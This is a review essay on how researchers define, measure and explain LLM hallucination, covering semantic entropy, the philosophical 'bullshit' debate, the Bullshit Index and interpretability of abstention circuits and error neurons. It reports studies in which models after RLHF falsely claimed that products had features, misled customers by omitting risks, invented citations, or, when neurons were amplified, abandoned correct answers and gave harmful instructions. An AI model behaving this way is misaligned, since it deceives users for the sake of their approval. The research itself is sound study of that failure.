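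where $p_c$ is the probability that an answer has the meaning shared by cluster $c$. The main version estimates $p_c$ from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the cluster. When a company doesn't disclose those probabilities, a discrete version uses the share of the samples in the cluster.

Suppose ten answers to a question about someone's birthday name four different dates, one of them four times and the others three times, twice and once. The discrete version gives

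$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$$

Entropy here is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If nine answers name one date and the tenth names another, the entropy is about 0.33. It is zero if all ten agree and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. The clustering matters because a model can word the same date in ten ways. Entropy computed over exact wordings would then be 2.30, while the semantic entropy would be zero.

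Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. They withheld the passages containing the answers because the models made too few errors to study when given them. For each question they also took a separate answer at a temperature of 0.1, graded it, and checked whether the entropy predicted that it was wrong. They scored these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

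Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without the clustering, 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations, and 0.698 for showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the best one was true. The discrete version also outperformed the other methods on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, of which 45 were false. These were good results in 2024, but the models are now old.

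Farquhar and colleagues graded answers as right or wrong and did not label arbitrary errors separately, so the test's scores measure how well entropy predicts errors of every kind, not just confabulations. They infer from the good scores that confabulations were a principal kind of error. That is a fair inference for those six models, but entropy would predict errors less well in a model whose errors were mostly consistent.

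Entropy also measures variation, and varied answers can all be correct. Ten requests for a study of sleep in honeybees could return ten different real studies, giving an entropy of 2.30. The clustering can also cause false alarms. In one case, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others, and the method treated these as different meanings.

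The measurement also does not identify a cause. Farquhar and colleagues write that their method detects errors "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge", but this does not fit their own example well, because the model sometimes produced the correct target of sotorasib. Other researchers have kept both the definition and the explanation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model lacks a "stable underlying semantic belief", which explains one mental term, "confabulation", with another, "belief".

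### Wrong under every prompt

Yarin Gal, one of the four researchers who introduced semantic entropy for detecting confabulations in 2024, also worked on *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, which uses "confabulation" only for errors that persist. To test for persistence, its researchers re-ask each question that a model answered wrongly, using 30 paraphrases, several instructions about how to answer, and five sampling settings. If any combination produces the right answer, they label the question a semantic illusion. If none does but the model expresses doubt at least once, they label it "expressed uncertainty" and don't count it as hallucination. They label it a confabulation only if every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt.

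The two definitions classify the same ten answers differently:

| Ten answers to one question | Farquhar and colleagues | *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation, if no other prompt produces the right answer or an expression of doubt |
| Ten different wrong answers | Confabulation | Confabulation, on the same condition |
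| Some right, some wrong | The wrong ones are confabulations | Semantic illusion, if the first answer was wrong |

A model that gives the same wrong birthday ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero, so the 2024 method does not detect the error. Under the newer definition, that birthday is the standard case of confabulation, while the sotorasib error, which Farquhar and colleagues chose to illustrate confabulation, is a semantic illusion. De Boer and colleagues use the question about Moses and the ark as an example of confabulation, though the term "semantic illusion" is modelled on it.

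The 2026 experiment used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and trivia questions with no source text. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the questions that the models got wrong were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The researchers then added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of confabulations fell to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so any gaps in what they encode were too. Most of the "confabulations" therefore depended on the prompt not giving the model the option to decline.

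The researchers treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, because another paraphrase might still produce the right answer. But a lucky guess can also produce it, and a single right answer is enough for the label "semantic illusion". Suppose a model has no information about a birthday and draws a date at random each time. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings make 450 combinations. If the draws were independent, the model would have a probability of $1 - (364/365)^{450}$, or 71%, of being right at least once and so being counted as able to answer the question. Real answers vary much less from run to run, and the researchers' recommended procedure of about ten paraphrases with little or no random sampling would cut this probability to under 3%. They also checked that the paraphrases didn't hint at the answer, but this doesn't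 rule out guessing. On a typical semantic illusion, Gemma was right for 17% of the paraphrases and Llama for 13%. These rates are far too high for blind guesses at a date, but blind guesses among six or seven plausible answers would roughly match them.

The strongest support for the distinction comes from attempts at correction. The researchers ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, seven of which use some signal of uncertainty. Without the instruction about "I don't know", those seven corrected on average 29.5% of the semantic illusions that they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. The gap between semantic illusions and confabulations isn't true by definition, since the methods received only the original question and not the paraphrases. Still, it isn't very surprising that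 errors are easier to correct on questions that a model sometimes answers correctly.

The detection results were less clear. Without the instruction, the seven methods missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. With it, they missed an average of 50% of the few confabulations that remained, but the standard deviation across methods was more than 33 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any one method. The methods gave their highest scores to responses that expressed uncertainty, which readers can already see in the wording.

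The 14 methods didn't include semantic entropy, but they did include some related methods that detect inconsistency between answers. These did best at correcting semantic illusions. For confabulations, methods that use the model's activations did better than those that rely on its output. This is what we would expect from how entropy is calculated, since ten identical answers contain no variation to measure.

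Some methods that intervene in the activations also corrected a few confabulations without adding any facts, so the weights may have contained the information even though no tested prompt elicited it. However, one of these methods chooses from a list of candidate answers, and the list may have supplied the right one. The researchers leave open whether the weights contained the information.

Researchers seem to want to separate missing information from information that a model fails to use. When the team surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on papers about hallucination, 19 chose this as one of the most important ways to classify errors. Neither definition of "confabulation" makes this distinction, because both are based only on outputs. It would be clearer to write "a wrong answer that changes between samples" for the first and "an answer that stayed wrong under every prompt tested"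 for the second. These phrases are longer than "confabulation", but they describe what was measured, and a reader of both papers wouldn't think the papers were about the same errors.

### Plausible text with a planted error

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) defines "scientific confabulation" as fluent, plausible scientific text that is factually incorrect, a third usage that doesn't require repeated questions. To build its benchmark of 1,001 examples, the researchers had a language model alter answers that people had written on r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. The model either reversed a claim or replaced one term with another, such as "your DNA" with "your RNA". Human annotators kept only the altered answers that were coherent, relevant and false. In the final batch, somewhat under 60% of the alterations passed.

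The test measures whether other models can find the errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best average score of the nine models tested. Given two versions of an answer, it identified the one with the error 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Finding the exact place was harder. When models marked the wrong passage in answers with a replaced term, about 61% of those passages were unrelated to the error. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should be wary of using language models to grade scientific answers, which is reasonable for the models they tested.

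But these results show how well models detect errors, not why models make them. The model that wrote "RNA" had the correct sentence in its prompt and an instruction to change it, so it had no gap to fill. The researchers wanted the false sentence. "Confabulation" here describes only how the text reads to someone who doesn't know the subject. Asking the same question ten times couldn't show whether the label fits.

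## "Bullshit" and "lying": errors described by the speaker's relation to truth

Someone who hallucinates or confabulates is wrong in good faith. "Lying" and "bullshit" are harsher words, and both describe how a speaker treats the truth. On the traditional definition, a person lies by stating something they believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. An invented citation is therefore a lie only if the model believes that the article doesn't exist and produces the reference to make the reader think it does.

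The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" its technical meaning in a 1986 essay, where he used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. Sarah Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. The town may owe its good fortune to natural resources instead. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a liar rejects the truth but still has to attend to it, while a bullshitter can ignore it.

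The politician does, however, hide what he is up to. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* quotes another passage, which adds that bullshitters want to manipulate opinions and attitudes. In this full sense, a bullshitter is unconcerned with truth and also aims to conceal what he is doing. It is much easier to agree that a program is unconcerned with truth than that it aims to conceal something.

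### The argument that all chatbot output is bullshit

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that people should call chatbot output bullshit and stop calling its errors hallucinations. They define bullshit in general as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and "soft" if not. They argue that soft bullshit fits some of Frankfurt's own examples better than his official definition does. In one example, Fania Pascal was ill and told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog, but she was not trying to deceive him about how much she knew about dogs' feelings.

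Their next premise is that a language model, which computes likely continuations of a text, was designed to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. True sentences may be likelier than false ones, because people are right more often than chance, but this makes accuracy a by-product. They argue that a model is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it has some, they are the ones that its design suggests, namely to be convincing. A rock is also indifferent to the truth, but they add that a model, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences and appears to be making claims with them. They conclude that it is at least a soft bullshitter.

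"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues more tentatively that chatbots produce hard bullshit. Training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers think selection can give a thing goals that are much like intentions. On that view, a chatbot has the goal of passing for an ordinary conversation partner, which means misleading people about what it is doing.

The charge covers true statements as well as false ones. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a version for general readers, Hicks and colleagues write that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things". This gives the word an advantage over "hallucination" and "confabulation", which suggest that the model does something unusual when an answer is false. But the word can't be used to distinguish errors from correct output. If all output is bullshit, the word applies to a correct citation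 as much as to the honeybee citation.

The argument by cases also seems to apply to things that aren't bullshit. A departure board at a railway station has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths, and it displays meaningful sentences that look like claims. Yet nobody would call "Platform 4" bullshit, because engineers made the display depend on where the train will stop. Hicks and colleagues could reply that nobody designed the board to sound like a person. The argument would then depend on the premise about design, and we would need to know whether anything in a model's design makes its output depend on the truth.

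### Four replies

Fisher thinks Hicks and colleagues are broadly right, but that Frankfurt's concept doesn't transfer so easily to language models. Indifference may itself be a mental state, which a mindless machine couldn't have. Even if indifference is only the absence of an attitude, a bullshitter has to say something, and philosophers usually hold that saying something requires intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Pantsar and Fabry make a similar objection, that even the mild form of bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda.

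Her solution is a new term, "mindless bullshitting", which means responding to a request for facts with claims that haven't been assessed for truth or falsity. By this definition, a model bullshits when it only generates likely text. It isn't bullshitting if a program checks the draft against other sources before the user sees it, or if the model passes a calculation to software such as Wolfram|Alpha. This holds even if the answer is false or the sources are poor, just as a person who trusts a bad newspaper is mistaken but isn't bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues disagree about such tools, arguing that a model connected to a database uses the retrieved text, like any other text, to make its answer more convincing.

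Fisher's definition is useful because it describes a procedure, which engineers can look for. A transcript alone can't establish whether the definition applies, as her own example shows. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an incident she had never heard of. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record. ChatGPT seemed to her to have begun checking its output, but she notes that other users were still getting false stories from similar prompts. The second reply could have come from a check, a change in the weights or a different random draw.

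David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan would judge the output, not the process that produced it. Wyatt's talk on the dispute, *Output first*, gives three of their reasons. First, models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it, yet some of their output is still bullshit. Second, comparing a model to a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, since the human could have cared about the truth and perhaps the model couldn't. Third, a useful definition should apply to some outputs and not to others, but Hicks and colleagues have to call both of Wyatt's examples bullshit, one a chatbot's list of five articles that don't exist and the other a different chatbot's report that identified real flaws in the arguments of his draft paper.

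Wyatt then proposes his own definition, that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This separates his two cases, but it also covers honest mistakes. A librarian who looks up a book carefully but misreads the shelf number hasn't furthered the reader's search, yet few people would call the answer bullshit. The definition loses Frankfurt's distinction between being wrong and not caring about the truth, so "unhelpful" would work as well as "bullshit".

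In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) takes a more practical approach, asking what it means to call bullshit on a program and when doing so is a good idea. He argues that anyone who wants to do it needs to understand how these models work and what they produce, and to be able to recognise bullshit.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, objects that none of these replies fully engages with Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. His rebuttal accepts their framework and argues that it has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. He draws on philosophical theories of what gives an artefact its function, which are relevant because much of the original argument depends on what a model is for. He also presents evidence that talk of bullshit undermines attempts in education to reduce the harms of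 chatbots. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* describes one such attempt, in which teachers bring chatbots into their courses and train students to question the output. Routledge still leaves room for criticism of AI that uses more suitable concepts.

### Whether developers train models only to convince

The premise about design fits pretraining, which favours likely text whether or not it is true, but it fits later training less well. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, tries to extend it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the model's weights towards answers that the second program scores highly. DeVilling argues that people prefer fluent, complete and confident answers and mark down "I don't know", so truth has no effect on the reward.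 The preprint reports no experiment of its own, and the claim is too strong. People can mark down an answer they recognise as false, so truth does affect the reward wherever they can check it. Developers can also build truth into the reward, as in work DeVilling cites where rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful, though people found them less helpful.

In some subjects, training can reward correct output directly, without relying on anyone's judgment of whether it sounds convincing, because a sum has a known answer and a program either passes its tests or fails them. This is a problem for Hicks and colleagues' argument for hard bullshit. If selecting for humanlike text can give a model something like the intention to seem human, then selecting for correct answers should give it something like the intention to be correct.

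They could answer that training rewards truth only where answers are checked. No one checks most of the references a chatbot gives, so a plausible invention gets the same reward as a real reference. Grading that rewards guesses also encourages invention. This answer seems right, but it is a narrower claim than theirs. It implies that indifference to truth varies with the subject and the training, so a model's arithmetic might depend closely on what is true while its citations don't.

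### What a probe can show about belief

Hicks and colleagues also make a claim about what goes on inside a model. In the Scientific American article they write that there is not much reason to think its outputs are connected to any internal representation at all. Researchers can test this with a probe, which is a small classifier that they train on a model's activations. To build one for truth, they run the model on many statements already labelled true or false, record the activations $h$ at one stage of the computation, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

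$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. They then try it on statements that they held back. The model's own weights don't change.

Suppose a model names the wrong protein variant as the target of sotorasib, while a probe trained on other questions scores the right variant higher. That would be an error made despite stored information, because the model's activations distinguished the two answers but it still gave the wrong one. If the probe can't tell the variants apart, the error may be one of ignorance, or the information may be there in a form this probe can't read. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

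Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a related kind of probe, a classifier that predicted errors from activations better than chance. But a probe could do that by detecting that a question was about something obscure, even if the activations held no trace of the correct answer. Models that fail at one version of a task and succeed at another, as in *Before the Word* and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also provide evidence of stored information, although lucky guesses may explain some of the successes.

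Even an accurate truth probe does not show that a model has beliefs. The probe might have learned something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often a phrase occurs in print. Researchers can test for this with negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which is false but contains all the familiar words. The probe might also have detected information that the model never uses. To rule that out, researchers have to change the activations along the direction $w$ and see whether the model's answers change too. If the answers change, the model has an internal state that varies with truth and influences its output.

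Whether that state counts as a belief depends on the definition. Hicks and colleagues describe beliefs as internal representations that aim to track the truth, and aiming requires more than correlation. Someone who thinks aims come from selection could say that training gave the model this aim by favouring weights that represented the facts correctly. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness would not accept any probe result as evidence of belief.

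A successful probe would count against the claim that models don't represent the world, but it would make "bullshit" a more apt word for any answer that ignored the representation. It would also provide part of the evidence needed to call an answer a lie, though it wouldn't show that the model intended somebody to believe the falsehood.

### Measuring indifference

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) quantify Frankfurt's idea. They treat AI systems as agents with an "effective belief" and an "effective intent", inferred from what the system represents and what it prioritises. For each statement, their Bullshit Index compares $p$, the model's belief that the statement is true, with $y$, which is 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if the model claims it is false.

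$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, $\mu_0$ the average for those it claims are false, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and $q$ the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity $r$ is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that claims hardly depend on beliefs.

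Take four statements that a model believes to degrees 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Claims about the four statements, in that order | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The second row shows lying as Liang and colleagues understand it, where the claims depend on the beliefs but reverse them. The index also separates two kinds of false answer. It is low when a model makes an honest mistake by repeating a false belief, and high when the model disregards its beliefs.

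To estimate $p$, the researchers ask the model the question in multiple-choice form and take the probability it gives to the first token of the answer. This method uses the model's output probabilities, whereas a probe would use its internal activations. The index compares the model's answer to a multiple-choice question with its answer in conversation. A difference between the two is worth knowing about, but calling the multiple-choice answer a "belief" is an interpretive choice.

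The main experiment used two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In 1,200 shopping scenarios, a customer who could see only the prices of three products asked for one with a particular feature. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, in which the information given to the model said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it didn't, or left the matter open. Another language model judged what the assistant had claimed. These are the shares of Llama-3-8b's answers that claimed the product had the feature:

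| Information given to the model | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row contains errors made when the model had no information about the feature. In the bottom row, the model had the information and still made errors, although the information was in the prompt and not stored in the weights. In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, Llama-2-7b answered that the screen type was unspecified for two of the sets and that the third was not OLED. After RLHF, it suggested that the two unspecified sets could offer "deeper blacks" and "more vibrant colors".

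The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after the training, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it. The comparison with the multiple-choice answers supports this, but "indifferent" may overstate the change. After the training, Llama-3-8b was still about 30 percentage points more likely to claim a feature when the prompt confirmed it than when the prompt ruled it out, compared with 76 points before it. The index can also rise while the model's claims depend on its beliefs as much as before. In the last row of the four-statement example, the model claims that every statement with a belief above 0.25 is true, so its beliefs determine every claim, yet the index is 0.34. RLHF may have lowered the level of belief at which the model makes a positive claim, and the index doesn't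 distinguish this from indifference.

Results for larger models are harder to interpret. The index was 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which AI assistants recommend products or give advice. The researchers calculated it using only scenarios that stated a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risks. The truth was therefore unfavourable every time, which leaves a model's beliefs little room to vary and so little correlation to find. The correlations printed beside these figures also don't fit the formula. A value of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52, so a decimal point seems to be misplaced in the appendix.

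Liang and colleagues also counted particular kinds of misleading text, including "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. In one example, an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns but omits its risks. Checking individual facts would not catch this. In the shopping scenarios, paltering became more common after RLHF, and its estimated harm to the customer, based on how well the final choice served them, rose from 0.49 to 0.89. But human judges often disagreed about which answers contained these kinds of text. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the counts depend a good deal on who is judging.

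Liang and colleagues' experiment measures how far a model's claims depend on its estimated beliefs, which is a matter of degree and can change with training. Hicks and colleagues make a different claim, that a model is indifferent to truth in principle because it has no intention to convey truths. This would be as true before RLHF as after it. A model whose claims always agreed with its beliefs, giving a correlation near +1, would be sincere in Liang and colleagues' terms but could still be a soft bullshitter to Hicks and colleagues. A developer who wants to know whether a round of training did harm can use only the measurement. The developer could report the result without the words "bullshit" or "lying", by saying that after this training the model claimed far more often that a product had a feature which, according to the prompt, it lacked.

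## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

"Confabulation" and "bullshit" both imply something about how a model produces a false answer. Since 2024, several groups have investigated this process by examining and changing a model's activations.

### Familiar names and the default to abstain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024 by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". The model presumably had no information about anyone of that name, but such sentences in its training text usually end with a sport. When they asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and did not name one. Fine-tuning trains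 chat models not to guess, so the researchers looked for the circuit that had blocked the guess.

A single unit in a model typically takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of the model. For one prompt at a time, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others leading up to the first token of the reply. The resulting map describes the second network, so they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by changing activations there.

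On the Batkin question, features for sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" pushed it harder towards an apology. Features that respond to any text in chat format activated this group directly, so it seems to be active by default whenever a user asks something. An "unknown name" group, which also seems to become active by default when a name appears, increased its activation.

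When the model was asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated others labelled "known answer" and "known entity". These inhibited the "can't answer" features, leaving them weaker or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball".

The most revealing case was an error that occurred without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That is a famous paper in his field, but he didn't write it. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's own researchers, the model abstained. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, but several were weakly active for Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the familiar name had suppressed abstention although the model had no title to give. They then changed the activations in all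 four cases:

| Question | Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes outputs a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Doesn't abstain |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
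| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually abstains |

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes such "misfires" to cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. This doesn't quite fit Karpathy, because the choice of a deep-learning paper suggests that the model had information about his work. It seems to have lacked the title of a paper he wrote, though one prompt isn't enough to establish that.

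Lindsey and colleagues didn't expect the result in the third row of the table. They also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The study is good evidence that this circuit exists in one model, but it doesn't show how many false answers the circuit accounts for.

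They also leave open whether the circuit reflects some awareness of what information the model has or only an estimate, based on the name, of what it is likely to have. The Karpathy error fits the second reading better, because a familiar name usually means an answer is available, and here it apparently wasn't.

### How researchers found the entity features

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features of this kind in Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess could put an entity in the wrong class.

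To find features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a model's activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_j$, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $b$ is a constant. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities on which it was active from the share of known ones. A feature active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.85 for players. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that separated known from unknown players but not known from unknown songs would rank low. The best "known" feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best "unknown" feature on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

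They then added a multiple of one of these directions to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model abstain almost every time, while adding the "known" direction made it abstain only slightly less often than usual. Changing the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction reduced abstention much more. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The additions were about twice the size of the activations, though the researchers compared them with equally strong additions of random features.

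The autoencoders were built from the base model, before fine-tuning, yet their features changed how often the chat model declined to answer. This suggests that fine-tuning used a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the model had already learned in pretraining.

In Gemma, the "unknown" direction had the stronger effect. In Claude, the "known answer" features could produce an invented answer, while the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain when asked about Jordan. These results are compatible because the models and methods differ, but they count against picturing the circuit as a simple switch.

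Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" direction affects how Gemma retrieves facts. Language models contain components called attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and some of these heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the point where the answer begins. These heads gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced the weight even for a known name. An intervention that makes the model abstain may therefore also interfere with its retrieval of the answer.

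The same features had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the features shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" only a little.

In Gemma 2B, an older chat model, one feature best separated right from wrong answers when the model hadn't abstained. Measured just before the answer began, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732, where 0.5 is guessing. In ordinary text, it was most active in sentences like one reporting that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It may respond to undisclosed information of any kind, so the label "uncertainty" could mislead.

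### Neurons that predict errors

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error in single neurons, the smallest units in a model's feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. The ten wrong answers to a question could be the same or all different, so the set mixes errors that Farquhar and colleagues would separate.

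They measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's whole output, at the tokens that stated the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from these contributions, with a penalty that forced most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". These made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, there were about 35 among 348,160 neurons.

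On new trivia questions, the classifier correctly judged 70% to 84% of answers, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 68% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. It also did better than the random-neuron classifier on biomedical questions. On questions about invented entities, its accuracy was 72% to 97% for five of the models but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, where the random-neuron classifier reached 51%. In Mistral 7B, the random-neuron classifier already reached 81% on these questions. The correct response to a question about an invented entity is to abstain, so a classifier may score well there just by telling abstentions from answers.

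Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, to follow misleading text in the prompt, to abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and to give harmful instructions. Larger models changed less. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety.

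That word covers behaviours that people would judge differently. In the test with misleading text, a model counts as compliant if it answers according to a passage containing made-up facts. Someone who wanted a summary of that passage would call the same behaviour faithful. The results support the narrower claim that amplifying these neurons made the models follow the prompt more often in four kinds of test.

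To find out when the neurons arise, the researchers applied the classifiers, unchanged, to the base versions of the models. The classifiers still predicted errors better than chance. Fine-tuning had also tended to change these neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. Both results suggest that the neurons originate in pretraining, as we would expect if pretraining itself produces guesses. But the neurons may predict errors in a base model without causing them.

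Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version. They also found that a few neurons can predict errors. With two to nine neurons, their AUROC was about 0.96 on biomedical questions, 0.74 to 0.81 on trivia, and only 0.61 to 0.63 on questions from web searches. These results are hard to compare with the original ones because the team, unlike the original researchers, counted an abstention as incorrect, so a question on which the model abstained ten times would go into the "hallucinated" group.

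They disagree about whether the method located the particular neurons responsible. When the activations of two neurons rise and fall together, a penalty that favours few neurons tends to keep one and drop the other, more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately. The method selected no neuron in Gemma for all three sets of questions, although it selected two neurons for two sets each and selected both again in MedGemma. The name "H-Neurons" is therefore misleading if it suggests a fixed group of neurons that produce errors.

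The two studies also intervened in different ways. Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't repeat the compliance tests. When they switched off the selected neurons in Gemma, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they switched off random neurons in the same layers. They take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. The effect is small, and its direction is surprising, because removing a cause of false answers shouldn't reduce the number of right ones. The model may have abstained more often, which their scoring would count as an error, or the change may have damaged it more generally. They didn't test for general damage, and they call this the most important follow-up.

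### When the case for abstaining is outweighed

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked why models still answer when their activations contain information that a question is unanswerable. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families, on three sets of 1,000 questions. One set included questions with no definitive answer, and the other two included questions whose answer was missing from the supplied text.

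They sorted the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know", and all the others. Their commit-abstain margin compares the highest score in each group just before the reply begins:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive margin favours answering. In one unanswerable example, the margin for Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25. At a temperature of 1, this makes the best answering token about 26 times ($e^{3.25}$) as probable as the best abstaining one. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

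The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.811. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models' activations therefore carried information about answerability, but often too little of it reached the output.

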